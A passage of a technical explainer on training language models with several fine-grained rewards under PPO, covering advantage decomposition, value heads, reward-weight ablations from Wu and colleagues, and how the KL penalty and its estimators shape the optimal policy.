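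The runs differed in $\beta$ and $\lambda$ as well as in density. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both versions, aiming for similar perplexity, and ended with different values. They found that a higher $\beta$ gives lower perplexity and higher toxicity. The sentence-level run's lower $\beta$ may therefore explain part of its lower toxicity, but it should also have raised perplexity, which was lower too. Since the difference in $\beta$ alone can't explain both results, density is the most likely cause.

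The experiment was also limited to continuations of at most 48 tokens, so most can only have had a few sentences, and dense rewards might well help more in longer text. Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity measurement, with no human check. The sentence-level version also required more calls to Perspective, one for each sentence.

Completeness could use the same differencing. A scorer could rate the partial answer after each sentence and use the increase as that sentence's reward, so a sentence that adds a missing fact would be rewarded immediately. But Wu and colleagues trained their completeness model only on whole answers, so it might not rate partial ones reliably.

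### Combining rewards or combining advantages

Wu and colleagues add up the rewards and then compute one advantage. One could also compute an advantage for each reward component and add those up, because the sum of future rewards is linear in the rewards. This linearity also lets a value model predict each stream of rewards separately, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* to train agents with PPO to play Atari games.

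The derivation takes two lines. Write the combined reward as $r_t=\sum_k w_k r_t^k$, where $r_t^k$ is what component $k$ gives at token $t$ before weighting. The KL charge can count as one more component, with weight $\beta$. Now assume that the value model's prediction is the same weighted sum of predictions for the components, $V=\sum_k w_kV_k$. The surprise at each token is then

$$\delta_t=\sum_k w_k r_t^k+\gamma\sum_k w_kV_k(s_{t+1})-\sum_k w_kV_k(s_t)=\sum_k w_k\,\delta_t^k,$$

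and since the advantage is a sum of surprises with fixed coefficients,

$$\hat A_t=\sum_l(\gamma\lambda)^l\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{t+l}^k=\sum_k w_k\,\hat A_t^k.$$

Under this assumption, it makes no difference whether one adds the rewards or the advantages.

The assumption holds for perfect predictions, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. But a network trained on the combined reward won't make exactly the same errors as separate networks trained on each reward. At $\gamma=\lambda=1$, this difference affects only the noise in the updates, because $V(s_t)$ is the only prediction in the advantage, and subtracting a prediction made before the token was chosen doesn't change the average update. At $\lambda=0.95$, errors in later predictions also enter the advantage, so the average updates from the two procedures can differ slightly.

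Clipping a separate objective for each reward also gives different updates from combining the advantages before clipping. Suppose a token's probability has risen by 30% since sampling, the clipping limit is 20%, and the token's weighted advantages are +1.0 for factuality and −0.4 for relevance. With the combined advantage of +0.6, PPO stops raising the probability because it is already past the limit. With separate clipping, the factuality term also stops, but the relevance term still lowers the probability, since clipping doesn't block a negative advantage from reversing an increase. The token therefore becomes less probable even though its combined advantage is positive. In general, once a probability has moved past the limit, separate clipping pulls it back towards its value at sampling time at least as strongly as combined clipping does. This makes training more cautious, which may be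 harmless.

### Separate value heads

Predicting each component separately takes little extra computation, because the value model keeps one network and gets a small output, or head, for each component. If the weights, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ stay the same, the derivation gives no reason to expect separate predictions to produce a better policy. The heads do provide information about each component and some freedom in choosing the settings.

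In the worked example, the surprise at "1926," was −0.70. A value model with one output yields only this total. With three heads, a developer might find that −0.65 of it came from factuality and −0.05 from relevance, and that the −0.30 at "also" came entirely from relevance. During a long run, the developer could use the same breakdown to tell whether a falling component is losing reward on many tokens or is outweighed by the others.

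Separate heads also allow a different $\lambda$ for each component. Relevance could keep 0.95 while completeness uses 1. The final completeness score would then reach the first token at full strength, but with more noise. The heads can also predict each reward on a normalised scale, so that the component with the largest numbers doesn't dominate the value model's training loss.

The direct comparisons come from outside language and disagree. Burda and colleagues used one head for the game score and another for a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They expected the extra training signal to help, but a single head did slightly better when both kinds of reward stopped at the end of a game. They kept two because they wanted the bonus to continue across games, which a single head could not handle. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator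 with PPO on three rewards and found that separate heads led to better results on all three than a single head. This may be because the image rewards differ more in scale and meaning, which would make their sum harder to predict.

In work on language models, separate value predictions appear mostly where the weights change during training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a model on a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness, both given at the last token, and computes separate advantages for the two. The weight on the cost is a multiplier that training keeps adjusting, based on a moving average of recent costs. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) writes the resulting objective as

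$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{1+\eta}\big(\mathcal L_R-\eta\,\mathcal L_C\big),$$

where $\mathcal L_R$ and $\mathcal L_C$ are the PPO losses for reward and cost and $\eta$ is the multiplier. A value model for the combined reward would be out of date after every change in $\eta$. Separate predictions of reward and cost stay valid, because $\eta$ enters only afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this pair of value functions as usual in safe reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the separate advantages even though it replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds a threshold.

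In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) vary the weights from prompt to prompt. Their method writes the desired weights into the prompt, for instance 0.3 for humour and 0.7 for helpfulness, and trains one 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to follow them. It adds a value head for each reward, normalises the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, and clips each reward's advantage separately.

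He and colleagues compared methods by hypervolume, which grows as a method's results cover more of the possible combinations of high scores. On humour and helpfulness, their method reached 14.2 and PPO with a fixed weighted sum reached 6.8. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures were 10.2 and 9.0. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value heads, because the method also uses different prompts and a different objective. It was also trained with eleven settings of the weights, while the baseline had five, and more settings tend to increase hypervolume by themselves.

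Any benefit from separate heads depends on how well a value model can learn. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each size, to predict how often a fixed language model would solve a mathematics problem from a partial solution. The average error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds. They cite the difficulty of training value models, and the computation it requires, as reasons many developers have moved to methods without one, such as GRPO.

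Their task had a single right-or-wrong reward at the end, so it resembles completeness more than relevance or factuality. A relevance head only has to predict a reward a few words ahead. If the finding carries over to written answers, the completeness head would be the least reliable of the three, and completeness depends most on the value model to carry its reward signal back to the early tokens.

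## What happens to the answers when one reward is weighted more, less or not at all?

Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 in their main run. They also trained policies with a higher or lower relevance weight, and others with one reward left out. This was the first full test of the three rewards together. The automatic scores are averages over three training runs.

### Three rewards against one

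The main comparison covers four models, all built on the small T5-large network:

- The starting model, fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers.
- The fully supervised model, fine-tuned on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions.
- The single-reward model, which continued from the starting model with PPO on the overall preference score.
- The three-reward model, which continued from the starting model with PPO on relevance, factuality and completeness.

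The workers who had labelled the training data marked errors in the models' answers to 200 test questions. Wu and colleagues published the error rates only as a bar chart, without the numbers. The three-reward model made the fewest factual errors. It also made fewer relevance errors than the starting model and the single-reward model, but the gain must have been small, because Wu and colleagues write that they saw little or no improvement in relevance from reinforcement learning.

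For completeness and overall quality, the workers compared two answers at a time.

| Three-reward model against | Judged on | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | completeness | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Fully supervised model | completeness | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Single-reward model | completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Single-reward model | overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

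In the last row, the three-reward model has 61 wins and 49 losses. If the workers had tossed a coin in each of those 110 cases, a gap at least this large would occur nearly 30% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence that people prefer the three-reward model's answers. The completeness result against the single-reward model is stronger, with 39 wins and 19 losses, because coin tosses would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The lead over the fully supervised model could again be due to chance.

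Still, a draw on overall quality is a respectable result for the three rewards, because the single-reward model had trained on this kind of overall judgment. The draw may reflect the weakness of the preference reward model, which did little better than guessing, as much as the strength of the three rewards.

Wu and colleagues also scored the answers to all 948 test questions automatically. In the next table, relevance is the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model accepts, factuality is the share of sentences that the factuality model accepts, and completeness is the completeness model's average output. ROUGE measures how much wording an answer shares with the human-written reference.

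| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Fully supervised model | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Single-reward model | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Three-reward model | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

By these scores, training on a single reward produces about half of the three-reward model's gain in factuality and four-fifths of its gain in completeness, but it lowers relevance by three points. With three rewards, relevance stays level, although Wu and colleagues picked the weights so that all three rewards would increase during training.

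### How far the scores can be trusted

The three-reward model trained against the same reward models that produced these scores, so it learned to prefer whatever the classifiers accepted, including anything they accepted by mistake. Wu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on the development questions, which again favours the three-reward model. Zhou and colleagues describe the three reward models as approximations of the unknown true rewards behind people's decisions. A seven-point gain in factuality is therefore a gain in an approximate score, and only the errors marked by workers show that some of it reflects more factual answers.

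Later experiments on the same data don't fill this gap. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* calls its judges independent, but their accuracies and F1 scores match those of Wu and colleagues' reward models to the decimal, so the judges are probably those same models.

ROUGE doesn't depend on the reward models, but the four models' scores differ by less than one point. ROUGE also depends heavily on style. ChatGPT, given one example to imitate, scored only 40.92, although Wu and colleagues found its answers mostly concise and factual. Asked when the Rams, an American football team, went to St. Louis, ChatGPT gave the year in one sentence. The three-reward model wrote five sentences, starting with the founding of the franchise in 1936, and gave the answer in the fourth. Many readers would prefer ChatGPT's version, but a high ROUGE score here requires the background that the writers of the reference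 answers liked to include.

The two models trained with PPO also had different settings after hyperparameter search, with $\beta=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.99$ for the single reward and $\beta=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.95$ for the three rewards. Tuning each model separately is a fair way to compare how well they work in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from having three rewards. The $\beta$ values alone don't show which model had the stricter KL penalty, because that also depends on the size of the rewards. The three-reward model also benefited from a search over reward weights, which has no equivalent for a single reward.

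### Changing the relevance weight

For the next experiment, Wu and colleagues held the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3, and changed only the relevance weight. These are the results on the test questions:

| Relevance weight $w_1$ | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.92 |
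| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.63 |

Halving the weight made the answers 46% longer. Wu and colleagues read the answers to 30 random questions. For 24 of them, the shortest answers were the most relevant and the longest were the most factual and complete, as expected. The workers evaluated only the policy with a weight of 0.3.

If accepted and rejected segments are about equally long, multiplying the lengths by the scores gives a rough estimate of how much text the relevance model accepts. The results are about 48, 51 and 47 tokens at the three weights. This amount hardly changes, so the relevance model rejects nearly all the added text.

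By the same estimate, factuality improved less than the score suggests. Sentences that the factuality model rejects make up about 18 tokens at a weight of 0.4, 18 at 0.3 and 15 at 0.2. From 0.4 to 0.3, the policy apparently wrote the same amount of false text and added more true text, which raised the share of true sentences. Only the step to 0.2 seems to have removed some errors.

In one published example, the question is when the French joined the colonists in the American Revolution. With a relevance weight of 0.4, the policy copied three sentences from the passages, about secret supplies in 1775, the alliance of 1778, and later help from Spain and the Dutch Republic. With 0.3, it added a fourth, on Britain's declaration of war against France in March 1778. With 0.2, it wrote the same four sentences but named two treaties in the last one. The names added no comma, so they created no new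 sub-sentence and could not add a relevance penalty.

### When an irrelevant sentence pays

Wu and colleagues explain the effect on length by saying that the relevance reward discourages background and quotation from the passages. One can estimate how strongly it does so from the weights, although they don't make this calculation themselves. The earlier sum for a true but irrelevant sentence, at a relevance weight of 0.3, extends to any weight $w_1$. With $n$ sub-sentences, such a sentence earns

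$$0.5-n\,w_1 .$$

| Sub-sentences | $w_1=0.2$ | $w_1=0.3$ | $w_1=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

Adding a sentence with one comma increases the total reward if the weight is below 0.25 and decreases it if the weight is above that. A small change in the weight, such as from 0.2 to 0.3, can therefore turn padding from a gain into a loss for the policy.

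The measured lengths only partly match this calculation. Answers get longer as the weight falls, but they grow by 24 tokens between 0.4 and 0.3 and by only 11 in the step that crosses the calculated break-even point. Classifier errors could explain the mismatch. Using the error rates estimated earlier from accuracy and F1 scores, the relevance model accepts about 31% of faulty sub-sentences, so an irrelevant one is penalized by $0.38w_1$ on average instead of $w_1$. The factuality model rejects about 20% of true sentences, so a true one receives 0.3 on average. The expected reward for two irrelevant sub-sentences in a true sentence is then $0.3-0.76w_1$, which moves the break-even point up to about 0.39.

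The calculation also leaves out three parts of the training signal:

- If the KL penalty averages 0.01 per token, a sentence of 20 tokens costs 0.2, enough to turn the gain of 0.1 into a loss. Sentences copied from the passages may cost less, because the starting model already copied often.
- The completeness model may value a sentence that the relevance model rejects. If the sentence raises the completeness output by a third of a point, it earns another 0.1.
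- With a poor value model, the factuality reward at the end of the sentence counts for less at the opening token than the earlier relevance penalty does. In a sentence with two halves of 10 tokens each, the gain of 0.1 at $w_1=0.2$ then shrinks to roughly zero.

These corrections push in different directions, and nobody has measured their sizes. The calculation explains why a lower relevance weight leads to longer answers, but it can't predict the weight at which the length will change most.

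### Leaving one reward out

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with only two of the three rewards and tested them on the 500 development questions. Even the starting model scores several ROUGE points lower on these questions than on the test questions, so the figures below are best compared with each other.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Mean length (tokens) |
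|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.69 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.76 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.31 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.08 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.92 |

One example question asks how much it costs to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that overturned off Tuscany in 2012. The passages put the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation for victims, at about $2 billion. They give no separate figure for raising the ship. The four trained policies answered as follows:

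- With all three rewards, the answer says what the ship was, describes the accident and its 32 deaths, and gives the total cost of the disaster.
- Without the relevance reward, it goes through the accident, the salvage, the towing and the scrapping, and states the total cost twice.
- Without the factuality reward, it consists of one sentence, which wrongly gives $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship.
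- Without the completeness reward, it says what the ship was, when the owner received it and what the disaster cost, but never mentions the accident.

The date in the last answer is also wrong. In the passages, it belongs to a sister ship, the *Costa Pacifica*. Wu and colleagues comment only on the answer's missing background, although the policy was trained with the factuality reward.

In the run without the relevance reward, $w_1=0$ in the break-even formula, so every sentence that the factuality model accepts earns 0.5, even if it repeats an earlier one. The answers averaged 179 tokens against a limit of 200, so many of them probably stopped only because they reached the limit. Without the factuality reward, a true but irrelevant sentence earns nothing for being true and still loses 0.3 per sub-sentence, so a short, direct answer is the safest choice. The starting model made most of its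 factual errors in direct answers, and the factuality score in this run fell below that model's.

Leaving out the completeness reward changed much less. The completeness score stayed above the starting model's, ROUGE fell by 0.7, and the answers were eight tokens shorter. The other two rewards apparently improve completeness somewhat on their own. Wu and colleagues don't give error margins for these scores, and with three runs per setting, a difference this small could partly be noise.

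### Do the rewards compete?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the reward models compete with one another, and they suggest that relevance and completeness can conflict as precision and recall do. They also cite the training curves, in which those two rewards move in opposite directions at first. On their project page, they write that the rewards both complement and compete with each other. The runs with one reward missing can be used to check each pair, because if two rewards compete, removing one should raise the score of the other.

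Relevance and completeness trade off against each other. Removing the relevance reward raises the completeness score by 0.476, and removing the completeness reward raises the relevance score by 0.049. In contrast, removing either the factuality or the completeness reward lowers the score on the other, probably because sentences copied from the passages tend to score well on both.

The evidence is mixed on whether relevance and factuality compete. Removing the factuality reward raises relevance by 0.200, which suggests that they do. But removing the relevance reward lowers factuality from 0.825 to 0.771, even though reducing the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 had raised factuality at every step. If both of these results hold, factuality is highest at some relevance weight above zero and below 0.3. The change of question set can't explain the reversal, because the policy with all three rewards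 scored nearly the same on both sets.

A likely reason is that the table reports the share of true sentences, while training maximizes the sum of the rewards. With no relevance penalty, a sentence with a 60% chance of passing the factuality check adds 0.1 to the reward on average, so including it raises the total even as it lowers the share. If sentences are about equally long in both runs, the policy without the relevance reward collected about 47% more factuality reward per answer than the policy with all three, despite its lower share of true sentences. Relevance and factuality therefore do compete in terms of total reward, but using both gives the reader a higher proportion of true sentences.

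Answer length explains much of the competition between the rewards. Among the four trained policies in the last table, those with longer answers always scored higher on completeness and lower on relevance. But compared with the starting model, training on all three rewards raised factuality by 0.090 and completeness by 0.201, left relevance unchanged and added only five tokens. The amount of text in sentences judged false fell from about 26 tokens to 18, by the same rough estimate as before, so padding alone doesn't explain the gain in factuality. The starting model could evidently improve on two qualities without getting worse on the third, and the trade-offs appear when one compares the trained policies with each other. Merged models, which combine the parameters of separately trained networks, are another way to explore these trade-offs, and *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025)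 use them with the same three reward models.

In *ALaRM*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the factuality reward on its own. They reused the dataset, the fine-tuned T5-large and the reward models, and trained with three random seeds. For comparison, they trained a second policy on a general preference score from a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and a third on the sum of the two rewards.

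| Reward | Factuality | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality only | 0.752 | 116.8 |
| General preference only | 0.736 | 87.8 |
| Sum of the two | 0.738 | 98.5 |

The policy trained only on factuality wrote answers a third longer than those of the policy trained on general preference, and gained 1.6 points in factuality. Longer answers are to be expected when every true sentence is rewarded and irrelevance is not penalized. The answers were still far shorter than the 179 tokens that Wu and colleagues saw without the relevance reward, possibly because no completeness reward encouraged further copying. The training also differed, with about 30,000 sampled answers instead of 80,000 and updates to only a small set of added parameters.

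Lai and colleagues also checked how often each reward ranked a pair of answers differently from the general preference model. Factuality differed clearly less often than relevance, completeness or length alone. General quality, at least as scored by another reward model, thus seems to follow factuality more closely than it follows relevance or completeness, which push answer length in opposite directions.

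## What does the KL penalty do when there are several rewards?

Wu and colleagues gave each of the three rewards its own weight but used a single KL penalty for all of them. Working out which policy perfect training would produce helps show how the penalty and the weights interact.

For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $R_k(x,y)$ be the sum of component $k$'s scores over the whole answer, and let $S(x,y)=\sum_k w_kR_k(x,y)$ be the combined score. The penalties on the individual tokens add up too. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the sum of the token penalties is $\beta$ times the log ratio for the whole answer. With $\gamma=1$, training therefore tries to maximise

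$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[S(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{S(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The second form only moves $S$ inside the logarithm. Its denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all answers, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x)$, and call the result $\pi^*$. The objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore

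$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\beta}R_k(x,y)\Big).$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this for a single reward, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof. The same proof holds for several rewards because they enter it only through their sum.

Each weight appears in the formula divided by $\beta$, so only these ratios matter. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their combined scores differ by 0.3 and $\beta=0.3$, the higher-scoring answer becomes $e^{0.3/0.3}\approx2.7$ times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 73%. Doubling all the weights widens the score difference to 0.6, which raises the factor to $e^2\approx7.4$ and the probability to 88%. The KL divergence from the reference model roughly triples, from 0.11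 to 0.33. Raising $\beta$ to 0.6 as well returns the probability to 73%.

In the same way, adding a reward usually lets the policy move further from the reference model. For small movements, the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference model is about $\text{Var}(S)/2\beta^2$, where the variance is taken over the reference model's answers. The sum of three uncorrelated rewards with equal weighted variance has three times the variance of one, so $\beta$ would have to be about 1.7 times as high to keep the policy equally close. A reward that opposes the existing ones can instead reduce the variance of $S$ and keep the policy closer, for example if completeness mostly favours answers that get low relevance scores.

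The opposite can happen when the weights have a fixed sum. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) gives every reward its own KL term and makes the weights add up to 1, so the total KL coefficient stays at $\beta$. The combined score is then an average, which varies less than any single reward if the rewards are uncorrelated. Each new reward therefore makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the score and keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In the formula of Wu and colleagues, the weights add up to 1.1 and have no fixed relation to $\beta$.

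With these settings, turning a false sentence into a true one adds 1.0 to the combined score, which multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{1/0.3}\approx28$. Making one irrelevant sub-sentence relevant multiplies that probability by 7.4. Raising the completeness output by 0.2, about as much as its average rose in training, multiplies it by only 1.2.

These factors are far larger than the changes that training produced. Suppose the reference model had a 75% chance of getting each sentence past the factuality model. At the optimum the chance would be about 99%, but the trained policy reached only 82%. Some of the shortfall comes from assuming the same 75% for every sentence. For some questions the reference model almost never writes the correct version, and an answer with a probability of one in a million is still very unlikely after a 28-fold increase. The rest probably comes from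 the short training run, since the closed form describes the optimum and a real run can stop well before reaching it.

### One budget for all the rewards

The same optimal policy also achieves the highest combined score possible without exceeding a given divergence from the reference model. Every limit on the divergence corresponds to some value of $\beta$, which is the rate at which the highest achievable score rises as the limit is loosened. All the components share this limit, so the optimal policy diverges from the reference model where an extra unit of divergence adds the most weighted reward, whichever component that reward comes from.

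Suppose an answer involves two independent choices. The reference model makes the last clause relevant half the time, and a relevant clause earns a reward of 0.6. It gets a date right only 2% of the time, and the right date earns 1.0. Raising the share of relevant clauses from 50% to 60% adds 0.06 to the average reward and 0.02 to the KL divergence. Raising the share of right dates from 2% to 12% adds 0.10 to the average reward but 0.12 to the divergence. Improving relevance therefore gains more reward per unit of divergence, even though a right date earns a larger reward.

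| $\beta$ | Relevant clause | Right date | Share of divergence spent on relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 2% | |
| 1 | 65% | 5% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 15% |

With a strict KL penalty, the policy fixes the clause but hardly changes the date, while with a looser penalty it can fix both. Changing $\beta$ therefore changes the balance between the qualities even when the reward weights stay the same, so a developer who tunes the weights at one value of $\beta$ may have to retune them at another.

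The KL divergence also doesn't show which reward component caused it. A policy that has learned to copy from the passages assigns different probabilities to many tokens than the reference policy does. Copying tends to raise both the factuality and the completeness rewards, but the training log shows only the total divergence. At the exact optimum, one could split the log ratio of each answer into its terms $w_kR_k/\beta$, but real training runs don't reach the optimum. A limit on a single component, unlike the KL penalty, acts on that component directly.

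### Choosing and adapting $\beta$

In the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for $\beta$ and chose 0.3 for training on the three rewards and 0.2 for training on the single preference reward. Since 0.3 was the highest value they tried, a higher one might have worked better for the three rewards.

In the detoxification experiment, the sum of the sentence rewards differs from the single reward only by a constant, which cancels in the division by $Z$, so both would have the same optimum at equal $\beta$. At the values that Wu and colleagues chose, a continuation that is 0.1 less toxic than another becomes 1.4 times as likely relative to the other with the single reward ($\beta=0.3$), and 2.7 times as likely with the sentence rewards ($\beta=0.1$). The formula also explains why they found that a higher $\beta$ lowered perplexity and raised toxicity. A higher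 $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the original GPT-2, which is fluent but more toxic.

A fixed $\beta$ doesn't guarantee a particular divergence. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training. It computes the relative error

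$$e_t=\text{clip}\Big(\frac{D_t-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),$$

where $D_t$ is the current divergence, and multiplies $\beta$ by $1+Ke_t$ for a small constant $K$. If the target is 6 and the policy is at 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the clipping reduces to 0.2. With $K=0.1$, $\beta$ then rises by 2%.

The controller removes one of the difficulties above. If a developer doubles all the weights, $\beta$ eventually doubles too and the policy ends up the same, so only the weights' proportions to each other matter. But the rewards now share a fixed budget of divergence, so adding a new one leaves less for the others.

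The controller can also react too late. At 2% per update, doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 updates, and the policy may move a long way in that time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive $\beta$, starting at 0.05, in which the reward began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes the fall to the policy having moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

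*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combines the controller with several rewards from classifiers for different writing styles. It tries starting values of $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4 and discards every run that ends with a divergence above 20, because higher divergences tended to go with repetitive text that exploited the classifiers. This threshold comes from experience with one set-up and wouldn't carry over directly to longer answers, since the divergence adds up over tokens.

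Stopping training early is a simpler way to limit the divergence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has reached a certain distance. At the same distance, the penalty raises the score from the reward model but doesn't improve the quality that the reward model is meant to measure.

### The reference model as a prior

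Korbak and colleagues interpret the closed-form optimum as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the distribution over answers before any evidence. The factor $e^{S/\beta}$ is the evidence, which gets weaker as $\beta$ grows. The optimum $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence.

With several rewards, the evidence splits into one factor per component:

$$\exp\Big(\sum_k\frac{w_kR_k}{\beta}\Big)=\prod_k\exp\Big(\frac{w_kR_k}{\beta}\Big).$$

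Multiplying the factors is right when they are independent pieces of evidence. Factuality and completeness are not independent, since both tend to favour sentences copied from the passages, so the combined reward counts copying twice. A developer who doesn't want this would have to change the weights or the reward models, because the KL penalty doesn't distinguish a shift towards copying from any other shift away from the original model.

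In the Bayesian reading, removing the penalty by letting $\beta$ approach zero puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent and less varied. They concede that for some tasks only the single best output may matter, and answering a factual question looks like one of them. But the spread of a model's probability over several answers also indicates how uncertain the model is, and collapse removes that information.

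The Bayesian view also helps separate two kinds of failure. The target distribution can be wrong, for instance because the weights don't reflect what readers want, or training can fail to reach it. The policy that got 82% of its sentences past the factuality model may be an example of the second, since the rough estimate for the optimum was 99%.

Korbak and colleagues admit that their view gives little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. They also leave open why the average reward in earlier experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. The closed form gives this relation if scores under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimum for a given $\beta$ then raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and has a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma$ times the square root of twice the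 divergence. This would explain the experiments only if the policy stays close to the optima for successive values of $\beta$ as it trains, which is a strong assumption.

### In the reward or in the loss

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible answer, so training programs estimate it from the tokens that the policy has sampled. Let $q$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The two common estimates are

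$$K_1=-\log q,\qquad K_3=q-1-\log q.$$

Wu and colleagues use $K_1$. For a token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model, $K_1$ is 0.69 and $K_3$ is 0.19. Both have the same average over the policy's own samples, but $K_3$ is attractive because it usually varies less and is never negative.

Programs also differ in where they put the KL estimate. PPO subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, where the software differentiates it directly. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the second method generally gives the wrong gradient. The policy affects the divergence through both the log ratio and which answers get sampled, but differentiating the estimate captures only the effect through the log ratio.

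With $K_1$ in the loss, the gradient is zero on average, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. With $K_3$ in the loss, the gradient for a single choice is that of the divergence with the two models swapped, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The optimum is then $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(c-S)$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, the better one would reach 71% instead of 73%, and 81% instead of 88% with doubled weights. Only the ratios of the weights to $\beta$ still matter, but the optimum no longer splits into one factor per component.

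The gap in the example widens as the policy moves further away, and Tang and Munos found a similar pattern in practice. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, using $K_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward as a correct gradient at each distance. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models start far apart, and the correct gradient reduced the divergence between them while $K_3$ made little progress.

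In a whole answer, each token affects which tokens come next, and so how far the policy later departs from the reference model. A penalty computed token by token in the loss ignores this effect. PPO accounts for it, at least approximately, because a token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, again using mathematics problems and a reward for the right answer.

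| Estimate | Position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | reward | correct | stable |
| $K_1$ | loss | zero | often unstable |
| $K_3$ | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ | loss | wrong | stable |

Of the two stable combinations, $K_1$ in the reward did better. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative advantage on mathematics was 6% for one model and 16% for the other. On college physics, chemistry and biology, which the models were not trained on, it was 19% and 4%. This suggests that Wu and colleagues were already using the best of the four combinations. But Shah and colleagues trained with a single reward, used a simpler algorithm than PPO, and drew fresh samples for every update. PPO makes several passes over each batch, and after the first pass none of the four combinations gives exactly the right gradient.

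### Training without the penalty

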